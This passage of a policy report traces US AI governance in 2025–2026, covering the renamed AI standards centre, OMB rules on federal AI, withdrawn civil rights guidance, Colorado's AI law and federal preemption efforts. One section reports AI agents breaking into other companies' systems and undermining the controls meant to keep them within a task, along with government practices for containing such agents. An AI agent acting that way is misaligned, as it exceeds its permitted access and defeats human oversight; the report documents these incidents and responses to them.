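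Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long and that these standards would no longer limit innovators, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*. It is unclear which standards he meant, because every guideline the institute had written was voluntary. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, found the statement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick also promised that the centre would hold AI to national security standards.

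In a second article a month later, Carvao argued that the renaming marked a pivot from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to innovation, speed and competitiveness. This seems about half right. The centre kept working on weapons and hacking, which account for a large part of long-term risk. The loss of public accountability was more serious, though it took another year to become obvious.

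### The AI Action Plan and the NIST framework

In July 2025, the White House published the plan that Executive Order 14179 had called for. The plan gave NIST and CAISI a good deal to do. Officials recommended an "evaluations ecosystem" and help for agencies that wanted to run their own tests, and they told NIST to work out how organisations should respond to AI incidents.

They also instructed NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework. Brookings, the Washington think tank, quotes the revision's purpose as "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". WBHM's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reported the planned revision alongside an order that Trump signed the same day against "woke" AI in federal procurement. The order brought bias back into federal policy, but with a new meaning: partisan slant in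 a chatbot's answers.

The three deletions do not include discrimination or privacy, so NIST could follow the instruction literally and still keep "fair, with harmful bias managed" and "privacy-enhanced" among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Officials might not accept that reading. The framework is also voluntary, so a company that preferred the 2023 text could keep using it.

NIST does not appear to have published a revised framework by December 2026, about seventeen months later. It has marked the web version of the trustworthiness chapter as under revision, so work may have begun. At the end of September 2026, its website still listed the framework under the old name, next to a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

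### What the centre tested

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). In 2024 the institute had published joint tests of two models. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These added to the partnerships from the Biden years, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

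As under the 2024 agreements, government evaluators get a model before its release and can test it again afterwards. Developers often hand over a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without first having to get around its refusals. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, the taskforce the institute set up in November 2024, and can run tests on classified systems.

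Edwards gives no breakdown of the 40 evaluations, but the agreements concern capabilities and risks related to national security. On this evidence, Lutnick's centre did more of what Kelly's institute had done best. In June Trump also issued an executive order on advanced AI security, which told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

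Three other projects went beyond these tests:

- **Agent standards.** CAISI introduced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, meant to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another's systems.
- **Confidential testing.** In March 2026 it teamed up with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate an AI system without exposing confidential data.
- **Government purchases.** In the same month it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

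The GSA partnership came closest to the subjects that CAISI had dropped. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI would supply tools and guidance for evaluating advanced models on a platform where agencies try out AI, and that CAISI and GSA would write checklists for other agencies. An official using such a checklist might well want to know whether a model treats applicants for benefits equally. GSA was also proposing a contract clause that would let the government test a vendor's system for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors.

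That draft lists bias and ideological content separately, so the older meaning may have survived alongside the new one. FedScoop could not establish whether the evaluations would test for the ideological biases Trump had targeted, and a GSA spokesman did not answer its questions about methods or publication.

The rest of NIST moved towards measuring performance. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that NIST keeps secret (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to answer the test questions. In August the agency joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme to accelerate AI innovation, and assigned the work to its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST 2026).

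### No director and no reports

CAISI meanwhile lost two directors in 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for his departure. The head of NIST also took over as acting director.

The fullest account of the centre's condition is the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which PBS News carried on 8 November as *AP sources* (2026). It reports that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, both of which anyone could check. Members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August. The claim that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office rests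 on two unnamed former government officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

The Associated Press put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The ceiling was the same as in the March 2024 spending law, although the centre now had agreements with more companies and also had the job of helping federal buyers.

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy. He thought this overshadowed the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. There is a case for keeping some of this work secret, since a detailed report on how a model helped with a pathogen might help someone misuse one. But the institute published its biology and hacking results in 2024. The case for secrecy hardly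 applies to present harms, because an audit of a benefits program is useful mainly to the people whose benefits the program decides.

Others argued that closer contact with Trump's staff might bring the centre prominence and money. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what purpose government testing served if officials also encouraged the biggest companies to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders to do it. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

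### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents that no statute governs, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

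NIST's landing page on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2017, has been titled *Super intelligence* since about the end of September 2026. In early August, the site's menu still used the old term. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but NIST now uses it for all AI, including programs that rank job applicants. Harris publicly argued the reason for the Biden administration's broader use of "safety", whereas this change does not seem to affect what NIST measures.

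By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly raised the loss of control over AI. Trump dismissed these concerns and blamed "negative forces" for raising them, but at the end of September he reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

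The companies' July 2023 commitments to Biden included testing for bias and discrimination, but the reported terms of the 2026 accord do not. The reported terms do include independent auditors, which the 2023 pledges did not spell out. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump described its purpose as keeping America ahead, but at least one member deals with a present harm in his ordinary job. Andrew Ferguson, another of the force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the regulator with the broadest power over consumer fraud.

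That autumn the centre published guidance on a frontier risk that the Biden-era institute had largely not addressed. With the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act without instruction and undermine the controls meant to keep them within a task. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming that an agent has been contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. MIRI had asked the institute in 2024 to deal with misalignment as well as misuse. CAISI now did so in part, in response to actual incidents and after the word "safety" had been dropped from its name.

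NIST's proposed update to its guide on handling security incidents could reach further. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cyberattacks involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that cause harm. More than 400 people, including representatives of civil society, had attended the workshop behind the plan. The second part might cover a benefits system that wrongly cuts somebody off, since that is a malfunction that causes harm. However, NIST had not committed to writing the second part, and the examples its staff discussed were mostly about agents.

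### The bills of 2026

Congress had still not given the centre a legal basis. On 26 February 2026, Cantwell and Young tried again by reintroducing the Future of AI Innovation Act with the Democrat John Hickenlooper and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. As MeriTalk summarises it, the bill would require NIST to develop ways of attacking and defending AI systems in tests, along with standards for detecting and watermarking AI-made content. It would also require safeguards against AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. The bill still includes the audits of temporary staff that Republicans added in 2024. The summary does not mention privacy, discrimination or the 2024 ban on equity policies.

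In the House, Obernolte's new bill passed the Science Committee unanimously on 25 June. It would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In 2024 the committee's chairman had called $10 million "more than enough". Obernolte now called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. Also on 25 June, the committee approved separate bills on tracing the origin of digital content and on a voluntary programme for tracking flaws in AI systems.

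Other members wanted compulsory powers, which neither party's leaders had sought for the institute in 2024. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". In November Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. Reviewers would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Commerce would write the regulations, but an intelligence agency, rather than NIST, would make the technical judgement.

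The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll finding that more than half of voters had weighed AI and data centres heavily in their choice. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting, and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. She had worked on the bill with Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. A cross-party group in the House had also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, returning the word "safety" to an official name.

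Democrats are not simply restoring Harris's definition, however. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for laws on frontier models and civil rights, but it treats these as separate subjects, and the frontier bills it describes deal mainly with catastrophe, hacking and loss of control. Trump will still be able to veto any of them. The bills to give the centre a legal basis will lapse if they are not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027, just as their predecessors lapsed two years earlier.

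## The discrimination, privacy and fraud measures after January 2025

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not by itself cancel what agencies had already done under it. Over the next two years his officials rewrote the rules for the government's own AI, withdrew most of the civil rights guidance and continued some action against fraud. Congress passed a law on intimate images that went further than anything Biden had ordered. Dealing with discrimination by private companies' software was left largely to the states, and Trump then tried to limit what they could do.

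### The government's own AI

Biden's strongest measure on present harms had been OMB's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024, which set minimum practices for federal agencies. On 3 April 2025 Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, replaced it with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Vought merged Biden's two categories of risky uses, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into "high-impact AI". The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on areas such as civil rights, privacy, employment, credit, health, critical infrastructure and strategic assets.

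The single label is closer to Harris's definition than Biden's own rule was, since it covers both a program that rejects loan applications and one that controls traffic. But the merger removed some protections. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required agencies to follow one set of practices for all risky AI and a further set for AI that affected rights. Vought kept most of the first set and dropped or softened much of the second.

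| Safeguard | 2024, for AI affecting rights | 2025, for high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with a cost analysis and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
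| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Not among the practices |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable | Not among the practices |
| Consulting affected communities | Required | Agencies must offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate |

In 2024, an agency checking an AI system for discrimination had to record whether its data included protected characteristics such as race, and whether other data, such as postcodes, could stand in for them. It had to measure whether the system worked significantly worse for some groups in real conditions. It also had to reduce differences that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that made the government's treatment of people less equitable. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system for decisions.

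In 2025 Vought kept some of these requirements. Agencies must still describe any data on protected groups, document possible effects on civil rights, and explain how they will reduce expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". They must stop using a system if they cannot reduce its risks properly. But he dropped the measurement requirement, so agencies no longer have to compare error rates by race. An agency whose facial recognition program misidentifies black faces more often might still discover this, because it has to monitor for breaches of civil rights law where feasible.

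Officials justified the new rules mainly as a way to cut red tape. In the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for agencies' slowness in adopting AI. Brookings saw the memoranda as a sign of continuity with Biden's policy, which is true of the general procedure but much less true of discrimination.

Vought also set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. Agencies had been due to follow the 2024 practices by 1 December 2024. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop then asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and had retired or pulled back four others. The Energy Department had relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted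 them. The Department of Homeland Security had published no update, although its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by their faces.

Auditors also found gaps. The Agriculture Department missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that the Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose its cases. Two had no documented impact assessment, and only one had records of data quality tests.

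Hiring is on OMB's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. But on 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, advised that AI used to evaluate applicants generally does not qualify as high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports OPM's reasoning that the AI is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the result. OPM wanted to reassure "overly cautious" agencies and thought that slow adoption was hurting the quality of hiring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence the outcome by summarising and recommending candidates, without any of the safeguards applying.

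OPM's reasoning holds for applicants whose files the official reads. If a program ranks 900 people and the official carefully reviews only the top 20, the other 880 get no independent review, and any bias in the ranking would harm people in that group.

### The order on disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, twenty days after M-25-21, Trump signed Executive Order 14281 against disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that can make a neutral-looking rule illegal because of its effects alone. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* gives the example of an employer's high school diploma requirement, which may exclude more people from some groups than from others. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that the Supreme Court first recognised the doctrine in 1971 and that Congress added it to Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute,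 in 1991. Courts have also applied it to housing and credit.

Disparate impact matters more for software than for most human decisions. The makers of a hiring program rarely intend to reject women, and the program can't be questioned about its decisions. Rejected applicants can usually point only to a pattern in the results, and the doctrine lets them start a case with that pattern alone.

Trump said he aimed to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and settlements that relied on it. He told the attorney general to repeal or amend the regulations that applied it to recipients of federal money. The National Association of Realtors noted that the attorney general also had to consider whether federal law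 overrides similar state laws.

The administration argued that the doctrine pushes companies to rebalance their results by race and "mandates, rather than proscribes, discrimination", a phrase from the order quoted in SHRM's *New Executive Order Seeks to Limit Disparate-Impact Liability*. The worry is serious because an employer who fears a lawsuit over statistics could hire by race until the numbers look right, and a software vendor could adjust scores to the same end. But the law already limits this. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, and the 1991 statute forbids adjusting employment test scores by race.

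The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had met Harris in 2023, rejected the legal reasoning. In *Trump's Executive Order*, it objected that the order pushed agencies to drop cases and ask courts to lift settlements the agencies had already won. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, but an applicant normally sees only his own rejection, while a federal agency can ask a company for records on everyone who applied.

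The order also changes how M-25-21 works. Vought told agencies to plan for "unlawful discrimination", and the administration now held that much of what a bias audit would find should not count as unlawful.

### Guidance on hiring, housing and credit

Agencies withdrew most of the advice they had written on AI and civil rights, or lost the basis for it.

| Subject | Guidance | Fate |
|---|---|---|
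| Hiring by private employers | Advice from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on AI and disparate impact | The commission took it off its website in January 2025 |
| Hiring by federal contractors | Labor Department guidance required by Biden's order | Trump revoked the 1965 order on which it mainly rested, in January 2025 |
| Tenant screening and housing advertisements | Housing department guidance required by Biden's order | The department withdrew it in September 2025 |
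| Credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circulars on explaining refusals by algorithm | The bureau withdrew them in May 2025 |

Withdrawing these documents did not repeal any duty, because none of them had created one. A statute still requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons. The bureau had explained in its circulars that a lender could not avoid this by saying its model was too complicated to understand. Lenders' lawyers can still read the statute that way, but the bureau no longer tells them to.

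Revoking Biden's order affected privacy less, since the order had never restricted what data companies collect. NIST still finished its guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025. Two months later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped a proposed rule that would have treated many data brokers (companies that sell personal information) as credit reporting agencies.

### Fraud, robocalls and intimate images

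Measures against deliberate wrongdoing did better. The Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue deceptive business practices comes from Congress, so it did not depend on Biden's order. Under Trump's appointees, the commission kept suing companies for allegedly deceiving customers about AI. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which it accused of misleading small businesses about what its sales software could do. It also became more lenient towards companies that make AI tools. In December 2025 it cancelled a Biden-era settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited Trump's AI Action Plan as a reason.

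The rule on AI-voiced robocalls also rests on a statute. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a cloned voice counts as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need consent before using one. The revocation of Biden's order did not affect the ruling. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal district courts need not follow the commission's readings of that law, so a judge could now reject the ruling.

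Trump signed Cruz and Klobuchar's Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Only two members of the House had voted against it. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, or to threaten to do so, as the abusive partner does in an example from Harris's London speech. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this.

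Civil liberties groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, had warned that the removal rule could lead platforms to delete lawful material, because checking a complaint properly takes longer than deleting the picture. They objected to the remedy, and the objection did not split along party lines. Both parties found it easier to legislate against a harm with an identifiable culprit and victim than against a biased ranking, where people disagree about whether anyone has done wrong.

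### Colorado's law and its replacement

Colorado had tried to fill the gap on private companies' software in May 2024, when it became the first state to require developers of "high-risk" AI to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Mondaq's *Colorado's Not Finished Regulating AI* quotes the definition, which covered any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on grounds including race, sex, age and disability. The word "impact" meant a company could be at fault without intending to discriminate.

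Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it only after publicly asking legislators to revisit it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). In August 2025 the state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the federal government intervened on xAI's side. The court agreed to a temporary stay, and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the law in the meantime, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

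Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists Trump's campaign against state AI laws among the pressures behind the rewrite, along with Europe's decision to delay parts of its AI law. The dates suggest that Trump's campaign was not the main pressure. Polis had doubts about the Colorado law in 2024, before Trump's election, and the first postponement came four months before Trump's order against state laws.

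The new law replaces a duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to tell people about automated decisions:

- **Removed.** The duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments are gone.
- **Before a decision.** A company must give notice that an automated system will be involved.
- **After a refusal or other bad outcome.** The company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for review by a trained human who has the authority to overrule the system.
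- **Enforcement.** Only the attorney general can bring a case, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

The law covers education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. It is stricter than OPM's reading of the federal rule in one respect, because it applies to systems that affect the outcome by ranking, scoring or recommending, even when a human makes the final choice. It also protects job applicants, whom the state's general privacy law mostly leaves out.

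Under the law, an older man dropped from his health plan by a faulty algorithm, as in Harris's speech, would learn that a program was involved and could ask a person to review the decision. The law is less useful to older people as a group, because nobody has to check whether the program drops them more often than others, and each person who asks for a review sees only their own case.

The 2024 law gave companies that followed NIST's AI Risk Management Framework some protection from liability, one of the few legal rewards for using it. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the rewrite also removed this safe harbour and the exemption for small businesses.

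Both sides were still unhappy in October 2026, when Weiser's office held a hearing on draft rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce wanted companies to have at least a year to prepare. He argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind future enforcement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) joined two consumer and children's groups in asking for stronger rules.

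### The federal campaign against state laws

Republican leaders first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

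The first of the administration's two arguments was cost, since a company that operates nationally would have to follow dozens of different rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that, by the trade group's count, states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. The group's estimate that a single standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less reliable, because it depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

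The second argument was that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid differences between groups. Trump's order made this claim and singled out Colorado. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission took up this argument, seeking comment on a proposed policy statement that federal law overrides conflicting state laws of the kind Colorado had passed. Colorado had already repealed its law by then.

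This argument has some merit when a model accurately predicts something that differs between groups, such as income, because equalizing the predictions would make them less accurate. It doesn't apply when the difference between groups is an error, as with false matches in facial recognition, because correcting the error makes the results more accurate. Colorado's 2024 definition also covered only differences that were already unlawful.

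EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said neither the president nor the commission had any power to override state law. No court had ruled on the question by the end of November 2026. The White House's objections to state AI legislation also extended beyond discrimination. In February it had told Utah legislators that a Republican bill on safety plans and incident reports for the largest models was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the state senate.

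Congressional proposals to preempt state AI laws became narrower during 2026. In June, Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed it. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would limit only state laws on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for developers of very large models. It would not affect state rules for companies that use AI, which include most laws on hiring, lending and tenant screening. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rule more protective than the federal one.

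The midterm elections gave states more room to act. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and a majority of governorships, Lau and colleagues report. Connecticut had passed a broad AI law in the spring, although the trade group had asked for a veto. Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

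At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who had written the Utah bill, proposed that the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).
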